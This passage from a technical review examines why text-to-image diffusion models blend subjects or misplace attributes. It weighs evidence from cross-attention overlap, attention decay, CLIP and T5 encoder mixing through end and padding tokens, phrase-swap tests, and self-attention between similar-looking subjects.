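| Object, its verb | 75.6 | 46.3 | 55.4 |
| Two words for the same thing | 84.8 | 77.4 | 66.6 |

The attention maps of words with no grammatical link have an IoU of nearly one half, so an IoU of 0.45 is not evidence of leakage by itself. One likely reason for this high overlap is that the maps for articles and punctuation cover most of the picture. The maps for nouns joined by "and" overlap less, as expected if each noun has its own object, but they still overlap considerably.

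In the row for adjectives, more than a third of an adjective's mask lies outside its noun's, though one would expect it to stay within the object described. The ratio of the two shares, 77.6 to 62.4, suggests that the adjective's mask is about a quarter larger than the noun's. With the prompt "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", the map for "rusty" spread widely and the shed was not clean. When Tang and colleagues changed the adjective to "metallic" or "wooden", the shed turned grey or wooden too, even with the attention maps held fixed. They add that this isn't always a fault, since a rusty shovel may well belong in a rusty place.

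Whether overlap between two words' maps is suspicious depends on the pair. Xiao and Legrady grouped 60 prompts by the kind of comparison they allow and ran each on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the same 16 seeds. Maps for an object and its attribute often overlapped, as they should when the colour belongs to the object. Maps for objects and backgrounds separated more clearly, with "apple" staying on the fruit while "table" spread over the surface below it. In a prompt for a red apple and a blue cup, overlap between "red" and "apple" is a good sign, but overlap between "red" and "cup" may indicate leakage.

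### Similar nouns

Tang and colleagues suspected that models do worse when a prompt contains two nouns from the same category, such as "giraffe" and "zebra". They sorted COCO's object names into categories and found 28 names that shared a category with at least one other. From these they made 1,000 prompts of the form "a X and a Y", about half of which used two nouns from the same category. Three annotators looked at each image and picked the objects they saw from the list of 28. An image counted as correct if the two objects picked most often were the two in the prompt.

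Tang and colleagues found an accuracy of 52 percent for nouns of the same category and 61 percent for the others, a statistically significant difference. The two masks overlapped by an average of 46.7 percent for similar nouns and 22.9 percent for dissimilar ones. Accuracy fell as overlap rose, from between 71.7 and 77.5 percent when the IoU was at most 0.4 to between 9.8 and 36 percent when it was at least 0.6. These are ranges because the paper reports similar and dissimilar nouns separately.

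Overlap was higher for similar objects and for failed images, and each association held independently of the other. A correct image of a giraffe and a zebra is therefore likely to have more overlap than a correct image of a giraffe and a fridge, so using the giraffe and fridge as the baseline for a suspect image of a giraffe and a zebra would exaggerate the problem. A fairer baseline is a set of images generated from the same prompt with other seeds, in which both animals came out well.

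Annotators recorded only which objects were present, so an image with both animals would count as correct even if the zebra had a giraffe's horns. The experiment connects overlap to missing subjects, and possibly to fused ones, but does not show whether overlap predicts misplaced features when both animals appear.

Marioriyad and colleagues found a similar pattern with 190 two-object prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They compared overlap with two other possible reasons an object might be missing: its word gets too little attention overall, or its attention is spread too widely. Both were associated with failure, but more weakly than overlap. Here too, the outcome was whether the objects appeared, as judged by a model that answers questions about pictures.

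### When overlap is a result of the failure

In one example from Agarwal and colleagues, the maps for "bear" and "turtle" were both strong in the same area, and Stable Diffusion drew only the bear. They conjecture that the model couldn't distinguish the two subjects there and could draw only one. Another of their examples is closer to concept mixing. The map for "bowl" was strong on the turtle, and the turtle came out yellow like the bowl.

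The bear example also fits the opposite order of events, in which the turtle is lost first and the maps overlap as a result. The model could start forming only a bear early on, for some reason unrelated to overlap. The bear's patches have fur, legs and eyes, so they match "turtle" better than the background does, and the map for "turtle" concentrates on the bear as well. An image with one animal would therefore be expected to produce two overlapping maps, whatever removed the other animal.

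DAAM makes this worse by setting a separate cut-off for each word, so the mask for "turtle" can cover the whole bear even when the weights are tiny. Summing the maps over all the steps also makes it worse, because the sum includes the late maps. Readers can't distinguish a cause from a result using either Tang and colleagues' accuracy figures or the averaged maps for the bear and turtle.

A third possibility is that something else, such as the starting noise, causes both the overlap and the failure. Betti, Baraldi and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Early Detection in Diffusion Models*, found that when a prompt named four objects, Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew all of them in only 27 percent of images and Stable Diffusion 2 in only 31 percent. Yet about 80 percent of such prompts succeeded with at least one of 11 seeds. The prompt was the same for each seed, so the noise must have made the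 difference. Noise that suits one large animal in the centre could draw the attention for both words there and leave no room for a second animal.

### What the early steps add

If two maps overlap before any animal has formed, the finished animal can't have caused the overlap. It therefore makes sense to look for leakage in the early maps, provided they contain anything useful.

Reports differ on how early the maps show where objects will be. *D-Fusion* (2025) reports that early maps don't locate objects accurately and that precise positions appear in the middle steps. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Easing Concept Bleeding in Diffusion via Entity Localization and Anchoring*, also found little meaningful layout at the start and little change near the end. But in examples from *Rectify Then Diffuse* (2026), maps from steps 5 and 10 already have rough regions that depend on the prompt,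 while the decoded image is still mostly noise. These observations are compatible if a rough region appears before an accurate outline. An early map may then show that "cat" and "dog" are concentrated in the same half of the picture, but it won't show details as fine as ears.

Betti and colleagues provide the best numbers on what the early steps can predict. They trained a network to stop a generation when an object was going to be missing. For each object, the network receives the attention map, a vector for the object's name and a preview of the final image, made by removing all the predicted noise at once. The table gives the network's results at several of the 50 steps.

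| Step | Failures caught (%) | Successes allowed to continue (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.2 | 90.2 |
| 10 | 58.4 | 90.1 |
| 16 | 64.4 | 93.6 |
| 25 | 77.0 | 93.4 |

At step 5, the network caught half the failures while stopping about a tenth of the successes. Stopping a tenth of all images at random would have caught only a tenth of the failures, so the network's inputs already help predict failure at that point. Betti and colleagues tested how much each input contributed by removing them one at a time at step 25. Without the maps, the network still caught 74.8 percent of failures using the preview and the object's name, about two points fewer than with all its inputs. Without the preview, it caught 62.4 percent. The maps may contribute more at step 5, when the preview is poor, but the test at step 25 can't show whether they do.

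The previews also help in deciding which steps count as early. In Betti and colleagues' examples, the preview contained the whole picture by step 16, so even in a run of 50 steps, a map from step 20 can already reflect an animal that has formed in the image. It makes sense to save a preview with the maps at each step. High overlap before the preview shows a clear animal is a reason to suspect that the overlap contributed to the fault, whereas overlap that rises only after one animal has taken shape is more likely a result of the fault.

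Xiao and Legrady built an interface for this kind of step-by-step reading. For each word, it plots the entropy of the map, −Σ p log p, where p is the fraction of the map's total weight at each patch. Entropy is 2.77 when the weight is spread evenly over 16 patches and 1.39 when it is spread evenly over 4, so a falling curve means the word's weight is concentrating on fewer patches. Another curve shows how much the maps change from one step to the next. In their prompts, the large changes came early and the late steps mostly refined a settled layout. The user picks a step on the curves and views its maps.

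They also observed that with two objects, the dominant word at a location can alternate between steps, which is another way that maps summed over all steps can mislead. Suppose a patch's attention is 0.6 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog" in half the steps, and the reverse in the other half. Both averages are 0.35, so the patch looks evenly shared, although one word clearly dominated at every step. Computing the overlap at each step and then averaging gives 0.1 instead.

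Averaging over seeds can mislead in the same way. Some of Xiao and Legrady's published maps combine all 16 seeds, which is reasonable for describing a typical apple on a table. But if the cat is on the left with one seed and on the right with another, the average will show overlap that no single image had. Diagnosing an image therefore requires that image's own maps. Xiao and Legrady warn that users may take the pictures as proof of causation, and they do not claim that the timing carries over to Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX.

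Early overlap rules out one kind of reversed explanation, but the starting noise could still cause both the overlap and the failure. Experiments that change the overlap provide stronger evidence. Marioriyad and colleagues adjusted the latent during the first 25 of 50 steps to push the two maps' centres apart. On prompts with two objects, this raised a human rating of whether both appeared by 23.3 percentage points. *Rectify Then Diffuse* reduces early overlap with a single change to the starting noise alone, and its examples include a lion and a horse that stay separate. If reducing overlap helps this much, it is unlikely to be only a by-product. Still, changing the latent changes everything computed from it, including self-attention, so these results don't isolate the attention weights as the cause.

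### Attention that fades

The other pattern in *A-STAR* is "attention decay". With a prompt that included a dog, a beach and an umbrella, all three words had strong maps in the first few steps. By the end, the map for "umbrella" had hardly any bright patches, and the picture had no umbrella. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the model started out with all three concepts and failed to retain one. They support this with a few more examples, including a missing ship, but do not report how often fading precedes a failure.

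Fading alone is weak evidence, because maps also fade when nothing goes wrong. In Marioriyad and colleagues' example of a bird, average attention to "bird" declined over the steps in both the successful and the failed image, though it started and stayed higher in the successful one. *D-Fusion* reports that maps narrow to details such as a cat's face in late steps, so the bright area can shrink even when the cat is drawn correctly.

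*Delta-K* (2026) found that missing concepts had weaker attention than present ones from the beginning of sampling and that it stayed weaker, so a concept can be missing without having lost attention along the way. *Diffusion Probe* (2026) associates failures with early maps that are scattered over several irrelevant regions. Both patterns differ from a strong map that later disappears, and all three may be separate routes to a missing object. Plotting a word's average attention weight at each step for several seeds can distinguish an object whose attention was weak from the start from one whose attention faded later.

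Late maps also can't show why a subject is missing, because they may be a result of its absence rather than the cause. Once the model has filled the beach with other things, no patch resembles an umbrella, so the map for "umbrella" is faint everywhere. If the picture contains something similar to the missing subject, the subject's map may instead be strong there, as may have happened with "turtle" and the bear.

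### Maps that reach past their subject

Overlap between two words' maps is an indirect measure of leakage. When a picture contains both a cat and a dog, a more direct measure is how much of the "cat" map falls on the dog. Zhang and colleagues studied such images with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and found that a word's map often extends past its own subject, onto the background or another object. For "a cat and a frog", the map for "cat" covered part of the frog, and the picture blended the two animals. Maps for attributes also spread beyond the objects they described, as the colour maps did for "a blue bag and a yellow clock".

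In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues call this spread the primary source of concept bleeding, which covers both merged subjects and misplaced attributes. In the introduction, they say only that it is "potentially" the primary cause and that the text encoder may have mixed the words already. Their evidence for the link is mostly a set of examples, but one comparison goes beyond matching maps to pictures. They adjusted the latent to strengthen each word's attention weights inside its own region and weaken them outside, then varied the balance between the two with the prompt and seed fixed. Strengthening alone left the subjects blended. As they put more emphasis on weakening, the blending gradually decreased, until at the highest settings some subjects disappeared. This is what one would expect if the spread contributes to the blending, though the comparison was made by eye on a few prompts.

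Zhang and colleagues find each subject's region by subtracting one word's map from the other's and removing the background, which they take from the start token's map. This is convenient during generation, when there is no finished picture to outline, but it is circular as a way to diagnose leakage. If the map for "cat" is stronger than the map for "dog" on the dog's ears, the subtraction assigns the ears to the cat, and the leak disappears from the measurement. For a finished image, it is safer to outline the dog by hand or with a segmenter.

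Given an outline of the dog, we can average the weights for "cat" inside it and compare the result with the background. Suppose the dog covers 5 patches and their weights for "cat" add up to 0.8, an average of 0.16. If the average on the grass is 0.15, the weight is spread across the map and there is little reason to single out the dog. If it is only 0.02, the dog is getting much more of the weight than the grass. The word may have leaked, or the dog may already look like a cat for another reason, so the early maps matter here too.

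### Leakage in real photographs

Photographs avoid the problem of missing objects. *Dynamic Prompt Learning* studied cross-attention maps made during inversion, which prepares a photograph for editing. Inversion runs the diffusion process backwards from the photograph and a prompt describing it, to find noise from which the model can reproduce the picture. The maps for the words in the prompt then indicate where each object is.

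In a photograph of a cat and a dog, these maps wrongly put some weight on the background and some on a "distractor", an object that resembles or relates to the intended one. Only weight on a distractor counts as leakage here, since the background isn't another subject. The "cat" map reached the dog even though the dog was fully present, so maps can overlap when both subjects are intact. However, the maps may just be imprecise, and the photograph need not look mixed.

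Errors in the attention maps become visible when the maps are used to edit a picture. The editing method Prompt-to-Prompt changes a word in the prompt and reuses the original picture's attention maps to determine where the new word applies. If the map for "cake" also covers the flowers beneath the cake, an adjective meant for the cake distorts the flowers. In a picture of a cat and a dog, changing "cat" to "leopard" can alter the dog. An unwanted change to a similar object suggests leakage to a distractor, while a change to the scenery suggests spill onto the background.

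*Dynamic Prompt Learning* corrects the maps by adjusting the nouns' vectors at every step. The adjustments penalize overlap between nouns and weight on the background, and strengthen each noun's peak. In a test on photographs with several objects and manually checked outlines, the corrected maps matched the objects better. Neither penalty improved the match on its own. Strengthening the peaks did, and adding the two penalties improved it further. Low overlap therefore doesn't guarantee that each map is in the right place, since two maps can be separate but both misplaced.

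The corrected maps also led to better edits. When the researchers turned cats into leopards and dogs into tigers in 20 photographs, correcting the maps reduced a measure of unwanted change to the picture's structure from 0.080 to 0.031. The reduction was much smaller, from 0.0191 to 0.0163, when they turned books into boxes and clocks into sunflowers. That fits the idea that similar subjects are the harder case, though two sets of 20 photographs are too few to establish it. In a separate comparison of 60 pairs of edits, 20 people preferred the corrected version 87.2 percent of the time.

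These results are good evidence that bad maps spoil edits, but this is partly because the editing method uses the maps to decide what to change. When a model generates a new image from a prompt, it has no step that copies a recorded map into the image. The maps come from the same calculation that forms the image, so a bad map could cause the mixing or only reflect it.

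## Checking whether the text encoder mixed the words first

An attention map shows how much each patch draws on a word, but not what the word's vector contains. If the text encoder has already mixed some "cat" into the vector for "dog", the dog's patches receive cat features even when the map for "dog" covers only the dog. In the earlier example with "cat" masked, the patch in the dog's region gave "dog" a weight of 0.881 and received no cat features, because the value for "dog" was (0, 1). If the encoder's mixing had made that value (0.2, 0.8), the patch would have received 0.881 × 0.2 = 0.176 of cat features with no weight on "cat", nearly three quarters of the 0.245 it received before masking.

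One can check for this by replacing parts of the encoded prompt and generating the image again with the same seed. Which parts to replace depends on how the encoder passes information between words. Most of the evidence comes from CLIP.

### What CLIP's causal mask allows

In CLIP's text encoder, a causal mask keeps every token from attending to later ones. In "a cat and a dog", counting the start token as position 0, the words can therefore mix as follows:

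| Vector | Words it can contain |
|---|---|
| "cat" (position 2) | a, cat |
| "dog" (position 5) | a, cat, and, a, dog |
| End token (position 6) and the padding after it | The whole prompt |

In the prompt "a cat and a dog", the vector for "dog" can contain information about the cat. The vector for "cat" is the same as in "a cat and a car" or "a cat", so it can't contain information about the dog. If dog features appear on the cat, they didn't come through the vector for "cat", though they could have come through the end token, the padding or the image network.

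The mask determines which words can mix, but not how much they mix. In *A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)*, Chen, Tseng and colleagues (2024) argue that the mixing is strong enough to cause visible faults. In their account, the vector for "cat" leads the model to draw a cat, while the vector for "dog" leads it to draw both animals, so the two blend or the cat dominates.

They tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 400 prompts of the form "a X and a Y", drawn from 17 animals. They then reversed the order of the animals and kept the same seeds. They used an object detector to find each animal, and counted an image as a mixture if the boxes for two animals overlapped by more than 90 percent. This method matched people's labels on 81 percent of 400 images. The table gives percentages of images.

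| Result | Original order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| Both animals, no mixture | 12.25 | 11.75 |
| A mixture, alone or beside another animal | 20.25 | 18.75 |
| Only the first-named animal | 46.00 | 47.00 |
| Only the second-named animal | 20.00 | 21.75 |
| Neither | 1.50 | 0.75 |

In both orders, the first-named animal appeared alone more than twice as often as the second, so the bias follows word order rather than the choice of animals. In one of the orders tested with three animals, the first appeared alone in 24.7 percent of images, the second in 14.4 percent and the third in 4.8 percent.

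A causal mask could produce this bias, because every later vector can contain information about the first animal. But people may also often name the main subject first when they caption a picture, and the image network could have learned that pattern from its training data. The order effect doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

Chen and colleagues also tested the vectors more directly by blocking the image patches from attending to some of the tokens. When they blocked "a cat and", leaving "a dog" and the start, end and padding tokens, 82 percent of images showed only the second animal. The blocked animal still appeared in 14.75 percent, either alone, beside the other animal or blended with it. When they blocked "and a dog" instead, the blocked animal appeared in only 6.5 percent. The causal mask should produce a difference in this direction, because only the "dog" vector can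 contain information about the other animal. But the gap is only about 8 points, and the "dog" vector usually led to a plain dog, which suggests that the word vectors are a real but fairly small source of mixing in these prompts.

### Content in the end and padding tokens

The same study found that with all five words blocked, 96 percent of images still showed at least one of the animals or a mixture of them. The start token comes before every word, so the animals must have come through the end and padding tokens. The second-named animal now appeared alone more often than the first, in 42 percent of images against 33.25 percent. This counts against the idea that the first word dominates because later vectors accumulate it. If that were right, the end and padding tokens should show the strongest bias toward the first word, because they come last.

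CLIP's training explains why the end token holds so much. CLIP learned to match captions with pictures by comparing each picture with the end token's vector alone, so that vector has to summarise the caption, while the word vectors get no direct training signal. *Padding Tone* (2025) tested how much the end token's vector holds by replacing all the others with neutral vectors from a prompt made only of padding. In Stable Diffusion 2, the resulting images scored 0.31 on an automatic measure of how well they matched the prompt, compared with 0.33 for the full prompt. In Stable Diffusion XL, the scores were 0.30 and 0.34.

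The end token summarizes the whole prompt, so it doesn't correspond to any one region of the image. Any patch of the dog that attends to it also receives some information about "cat", and restricting the token's attention map to the dog's region wouldn't prevent this.

In *Magnet*, Zhuang, Hu and Gao (2024) encoded phrases such as "black sheep" with and without the colour word and swapped the resulting vectors. When they replaced only the vector for "sheep" with its colourless version, Stable Diffusion still tended to draw the colour. When they replaced the end and padding vectors, the pictures looked more realistic but lost unusual colours, such as those of a black sheep or a blue apple. At least in the few examples shown, the end and padding vectors therefore contributed more to an unusual colour than the noun's own vector did.

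Zhuang and colleagues also found entangled padding vectors. For a prompt with a bird and a car, the attention maps for the two nouns didn't overlap, but the maps for some padding tokens covered both objects. They attribute colour leakage and objects that stick together to this entanglement. Someone looking only at the word maps would have concluded that attention kept the two subjects apart.

*Padding Tone* seems to contradict this. In Stable Diffusion 2 and XL, replacing the padding with neutral vectors left the images almost unchanged. But the study didn't include Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was used in most of Magnet's experiments and fills the unused positions with repeated end tokens. Magnet's swap also replaced the end and padding vectors together, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the padding. For a given image, it is better to replace them separately.

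Their repair, also called Magnet, leaves the end and padding vectors alone and adjusts only the nouns. For "a red car and a yellow cat", the new vector for "car" is

"car" + α × ("car" in "red car" − "car" alone) − β × ("car" in "yellow car" − "car" alone)

where α and β set the strength of the pull towards red and the push away from yellow. In practice, Magnet averages the differences over five objects similar to a car. On 240 prompts with two coloured objects, it raised annotators' score for correct colours from 59.1 to 74.0. It did so with the entangled padding still in place, so a change to a word's vector can correct a fault that began elsewhere. A successful repair is therefore weaker evidence about the source than it may seem.

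In one example from *Addressing Text Embedding Leakage in Diffusion-Based Image Editing*, the prompt described a red diamond and a golden apple. An earlier method had encoded the objects separately and taken the end vectors from "a diamond and an apple", which leaves out the colours but still includes both objects. A mask then confined each object's words to the correct region, but the apple still came out with diamond-like decoration. Since the word maps were in the right place, the remaining end vectors are a plausible source of the decoration.

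The paper's method, ALE, encodes each object's description separately, with its own end and padding tokens. Inside each object's region, the cross-attention layers keep their usual attention weights but multiply them by values from that object's separate encoding. The apple's region then receives an end token from a prompt that doesn't mention a diamond.

ALE-Bench, the paper's test set, has 3,000 edits of 20 images. Each edit changes the colour, material or identity of one to three objects. The main score for mixing between the edited objects is the CLIP similarity between one object's region and another object's description, so lower is better. ALE scored 15.28, and the best of four earlier methods scored 16.69. A similar score for unwanted changes to the background fell from 19.59 to 16.03. ALE's edited images also matched the prompt slightly better than any earlier method's, at 22.20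 against 21.89.

The size of a 1.4-point drop is hard to judge because an apple has some CLIP similarity to the word "diamond" even when the edit is perfect. The scores also don't isolate the encoder's effect, because ALE restricts attention by region and copies the original background into the picture at every step, which would help whatever the text vectors contained. In one example, copying the background alone didn't stop the objects from mixing, while separate encodings and regional attention together reduced the mixing. This makes the end tokens a credible cause, but the evidence doesn't establish the paper's claim that they are the root cause.

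### The phrase-swap test

Suppose Stable Diffusion 1.4 has drawn a dog with a cat's ears for "a cat and a dog". The test replaces one part of the encoded prompt at a time:

1. Save the image, the seed, the settings and all 77 text vectors. Find several other seeds that give the same fault, and a few that give two normal animals.
2. Encode the dog's phrase without the cat. The word should keep its position, because CLIP encodes a token's position along with its meaning. "Dog" is at position 2 in "a dog" but at position 5 in the full prompt. Chen and colleagues used "a photo of a dog", which puts it at position 5.
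3. Put the new "dog" vector into the full prompt and leave the other 76 unchanged. Generate the image again with the same seed. With classifier-free guidance, change only the run that uses the prompt.
4. Restore the original "dog" vector and replace the end token's vector. Then restore that and replace the padding.
5. Replace all of these vectors together.

If the encoder splits a word into several tokens, all of them need replacing. Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) found in *Follow the Flow* that one token often carries the whole word's meaning. In FLUX, "pelican" is split into "pe", "lic" and "an", and only "lic" produced a pelican by itself.

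Replacements for the end and padding vectors are harder to choose. For a misplaced colour, they can come from the same prompt without its colour words. For a prompt with a dog and a cat, the end vector from "a photo of a dog" would remove catlike features from the dog's ears but might also remove the cat from the picture. ALE avoids this by using the dog's separate encoding only inside the dog's outline and the original vectors everywhere else.

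The test also needs a control, because almost any change to the text vectors alters the image, and the ears may become normal by luck. One option is to insert a "dog" vector from another prompt that mentions a cat, such as "a cat near a dog". If this returns the ears to normal about as often as the vector from "a photo of a dog" does, encoding "dog" without a cat in the prompt made no particular difference. Running the swap on the seeds that gave two normal animals also shows how often it creates a fault.

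| What happens across several seeds | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Replacing "dog" corrects the ears | The encoder put cat features into the vector for "dog" |
| Replacing the end or padding vectors corrects them | The features came through tokens that hold the whole prompt |
| Only replacing all of them corrects the ears | Both routes carried cat features, and either was enough |
| No replacement corrects them | The fault probably arose inside the image network, or the words' vectors are similar even without context |
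| The cat disappears, or the picture becomes distorted | The swap removed something the model needed, so the test gives no answer |

In the fourth case, the encoder may still have contributed. CLIP gives some words, such as "penguin" and "panda", similar vectors even when it encodes them separately. When Chen and colleagues compared pairs of animals, pairs with more similar vectors tended to have more overlapping attention maps in the early steps. A swap can remove the information about "cat" that the encoder mixed into the vector for "dog", but not the similarity the two words' vectors have when encoded separately.

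The last row is common. Chen and colleagues replaced the second animal's vector in all 400 of their prompts. In percent of images:

| Result | Original vectors | Second animal's vector replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Both animals, no mixture | 12.25 | 7.00 |
| A mixture, alone or beside another animal | 20.25 | 17.25 |
| Only the first-named animal | 46.00 | 44.00 |
| Only the second-named animal | 20.00 | 30.25 |
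| Neither | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The swap reduced the bias towards the first animal, as expected from the causal mask. But mixtures fell by only 3 points, which could be chance with 400 images, and the share of images with two separate animals fell by almost half. Chen and colleagues conclude that the original vector also carries general information about the prompt, which the model needs to draw both animals. If a dog no longer has cat ears because the model didn't draw the cat at all, we can't tell from the swap where the ears came from.

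Chen and colleagues got better results by adjusting each animal's vector instead of replacing it, making it closer to its separately encoded version and less similar to the other words. On a comparable set of prompts, mixtures fell from 21.5 to 17 percent, and images with two separate animals rose slightly, from 14.5 to 15 percent. The ratio of images with only the first animal to images with only the second fell from 2.65 to 1.39, where 1 would mean no bias. (The "125.42%" improvement in the paper's abstract is a difference in percentage points; the distance from 1 shrank by about three quarters.) The two animals' attention maps also moved further apart, by 13.6 percent on the paper's measure. Some of the overlap between maps can therefore start in the encoder, even though it appears in the image network.

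Replacing the end vectors is riskier. *Addressing Text Embedding Leakage in Diffusion-Based Image Editing* reports that replacing them with zeros or with the end vectors of an empty prompt badly damaged the picture. A blank vector removes everything the end token held, not just the cat, so a replacement should differ from the original only in the suspected feature.

### T5 and language-model encoders

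FLUX gets its word vectors from T5, which has no causal mask, so information can pass from the second noun to the first as easily as from the first to the second. Kaplan and colleagues measured how often information passes between words. They encoded a full prompt, kept the vectors of one word or expression, replaced the rest with neutral padding and generated an image. They then generated a second image from the same word or expression encoded alone. If something else from the prompt appeared only in the first image, they counted it as information that had passed into the kept vectors.

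In the fast version of FLUX, this happened in 10.65 percent of 15,950 pairs. Earlier words affected later ones about as often as the reverse, as one would expect without a causal mask. Much of this was harmless, since "old" and "man" in "an old man" are supposed to affect each other. After the researchers removed pairs that belong together, only 6.5 percent of cases remained. These figures are approximate because the vision-language model that judged the images agreed with people about 81 percent of the time. In "a green dog", the vector for "dog" produced a dog with no green in it. With T5, the starting assumption should therefore be that the word vectors are mostly unmixed.

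When T5 does mix words, the effect can be large. For "a pool by a table", the vector for "pool" produced a pool table. The researchers collected 110 prompts in which FLUX chose the wrong meaning of a word despite clear context, such as baseball bats for "bats fly around a baseball stadium". They then encoded the misread phrase alone ("bats fly") and put the result back into the full prompt. Wrong meanings fell from 94 to 14 percent in the fast version of FLUX and from 79 to 20 percent in FLUX-dev. RAG-Diffusion, which restricts each item's attention to a box, reduced them only to 43 and 39 percent.

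This is the clearest success for the phrase swap, but the researchers chose the prompts because they fail, so the percentages don't measure how common such errors are. The experiment shows that a fault in FLUX can begin in the encoder. It doesn't show that animals blend there, because encoding "bats" as sports equipment is an error of using the wrong concept, whereas a horse with a cow's ears combines two correct ones.

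The same study's results suggest that the test is less reliable on CLIP. In SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL, 55 percent of words and expressions had no token that could produce the item alone, compared with 11 percent in FLUX. The end token alone produced an image matching the prompt in 62 percent of cases, not far below the full prompt's 73 percent. Replacing a single word's vector in a CLIP model therefore leaves most of the content unchanged, so a negative result is weak evidence until the end token has been tested too.

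Joint attention can also add information to the text vectors after they leave the encoder. *Padding Tone* found that T5's padding vectors carry almost no information at that point, and replacing them there had no visible effect on FLUX's images, but the image network then writes information into them. To detect this, the researchers replaced the prompt's word vectors with neutral ones before every attention block at every step, so that only the padding could carry information about the prompt. The results still resembled the normal images, with a similarity of 0.72, compared with 0.46 when the padding was neutral as well. For "a cozy living room with a raccoon napping on the couch", the padding supplied the cosy style but not the rest of the scene.

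In FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, a swap at the encoder's output tests only the encoder, because words can still exchange information inside the image network. Ventura and colleagues tested suppressing that exchange. The single CLIP vector that bypasses attention also remains unchanged unless the test replaces it separately. Removing the padding altogether is a bad shortcut because it can itself cause concepts to mix. When FLUX generated "a boy visiting a zoo" without padding, one of the animals was a cross between a giraffe and a horse. The animals looked normal with the padding restored.

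An encoder trained together with the image network can learn to store prompt content in the padding, as *Padding Tone* found in both such models it examined. In one, built on the language model LLaMA, padding alone gave images closer to the normal ones than the words alone did. For such models, the padding swap is best done near the start of the test.

Some newer systems use a language model as the encoder. Sana uses Gemma, which has a causal mask like CLIP but was trained on large amounts of text instead of captioned pictures. Kaplan and colleagues found that information passed between 17.45 percent of pairs in Sana. In their example of a black baseball hat with a flame decal, it always passed from earlier words to later ones. They didn't find a dominant end token like CLIP's, so a causal mask alone doesn't create one, and CLIP's training more likely explains its dominant end token.

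*CCG Diffusion* (Yamaki, Mochihashi and colleagues, 2026) directly compares Sana and Stable Diffusion 1.4. The methods run on both models include Structured Diffusion Guidance, which encodes a prompt's noun phrases separately, much as the phrase-swap test does. The table gives scores for attaching properties to the right objects, on 300 prompts per property with ten seeds each.

| Property | Stable Diffusion, unchanged | Stable Diffusion, phrases encoded separately | Sana, unchanged | Sana, phrases encoded separately |
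|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.379 | 0.359 | 0.680 | 0.476 |
| Shape | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.525 | 0.394 |
| Texture | 0.417 | 0.399 | 0.641 | 0.525 |

Encoding the phrases separately made almost no difference on Stable Diffusion and made results much worse on Sana. It should have helped if mixing in the encoder were the main reason for misplaced colours. However, the method had no existing version for Sana, so Yamaki and colleagues adapted it themselves, and some of the damage may come from a poor fit between the method and the model.

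Their own method instead gives the encoder more context. For a prompt with two objects, it adds a prefix such as "On the left side, a blue banana. On the right side, a green vase." and then repeats the original prompt. Removing the prefix lowered the colour score by 0.065 on Sana but by only 0.021 on Stable Diffusion. Yamaki and colleagues suggest that Gemma represents which colour belongs to which object, while CLIP does this poorly. That would also explain why separate encoding hurts Sana more, since it discards useful context. This is a conjecture, because the two systems also have different image networks and training data.

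With a language-model encoder, a worse image after a phrase swap is therefore not evidence that the original encoding was free of mixing. A safer test replaces only the suspected word's vector with one from a prompt with similar grammar. Tokens that aren't words also need testing, especially in Qwen-Image, which makes heavy use of template tokens.

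## Checking for exchange between similar image regions

If the dog still has the cat's ears after the text vectors are replaced, the ears may have come from the cat in the picture. Through self-attention, a patch on the dog's head can take features from the cat's head without using the text. In *Be Yourself*, Dahary and colleagues argue that this exchange happens mostly between subjects that resemble each other. They think the same resemblance explains why one subject's patches attend to the other's name.

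### Why resemblance leads to leakage

An attention layer computes each patch's query from the patch's features, so two patches with similar features have similar queries. A kitten's ear and a puppy's ear are both furry and sit on top of a small head, so their features are likely to be similar, especially while the picture is still rough.

Two image patches with similar queries, q and q′, have similar cross-attention weights. Their scores with a word's key k differ by (q − q′)·k/√d, which is small when q and q′ are close. If no word's score differs by more than ε between the two patches, no weight can differ by more than a factor of exp(2ε), because the word's own exponential and the sum it is divided by can each change by a factor of at most exp(ε). With ε = 0.1, that factor is 1.22, so if the weight on "kitten" is 0.6 at the kitten's ear, it is at least 0.49 at the puppy's ear.

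The argument for self-attention needs one more step, which the paper doesn't state. Similar queries make the two ears draw on the same patches, but not necessarily on each other. The layer also computes each patch's key from its features, so the two ears have similar keys as well. If a patch on the puppy's ear scores high with the rest of that ear, it will also score high with the kitten's ear.

The size of each animal matters too, because the weights add up over patches. Suppose a patch on the puppy's ear has a score of 2 with every puppy patch and 1 with every kitten patch. If the animals cover equal areas, 27 percent of the weight on the two animals goes to the kitten. If the scores stay the same but the kitten covers twice the puppy's area, its share rises to 42 percent.

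Leakage can then increase from layer to layer. Once the puppy's ear contains some kitten features, its query becomes more similar to the kitten's, so in the next layer it draws even more from the word "kitten" and from the kitten's patches.

### Kittens, hamsters, crabs and lizards

Dahary and colleagues looked for this resemblance in the cross-attention queries of Stable Diffusion. They plotted the queries along their first two principal components, the directions in which the queries vary most, and coloured each point by the subject whose attention map covered the query's patch. For two pairs of animals, they compared queries from separate images with queries from one shared image.

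| Pair | Queries from separate images | Queries from one image | Result in the shared image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitten and puppy | Slight overlap | Mixed | The puppy has a kitten's ears and nose |
| Hamster and squirrel | Mixed | Mixed | The squirrel loses its ear shape and has the hamster's pink feet |

The kitten and puppy are the more informative pair. Their queries were mostly separate when the model drew each animal alone, so something about drawing them together brought the queries closer, but the plot can't show what. A puppy with a kitten's nose will have kitten-like queries however it got the nose, so the overlap between the queries could be a result of the animals' features mixing rather than its cause.

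Layout Guidance, a repair method, changes the latent so that each noun's attention peaks in its own region, which also pushes the two subjects' queries apart. It gave the hamster and squirrel distinct colours, but they looked like cartoons, and the puppy lost its face. Bounded Attention, the paper's own method, stops each subject from attending to the other and leaves the queries about as close as they were in the separate images. It drew a recognisable hamster and squirrel even though their queries were still mixed. Similar queries therefore don't produce mixing by themselves. They seem to matter because they direct attention to the wrong subject, and blocking that attention can be enough to prevent mixing.

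Points that overlap in the two-dimensional plots may be well separated in a third dimension. The plots' colours also depend on attention maps, which are least reliable when subjects have mixed.

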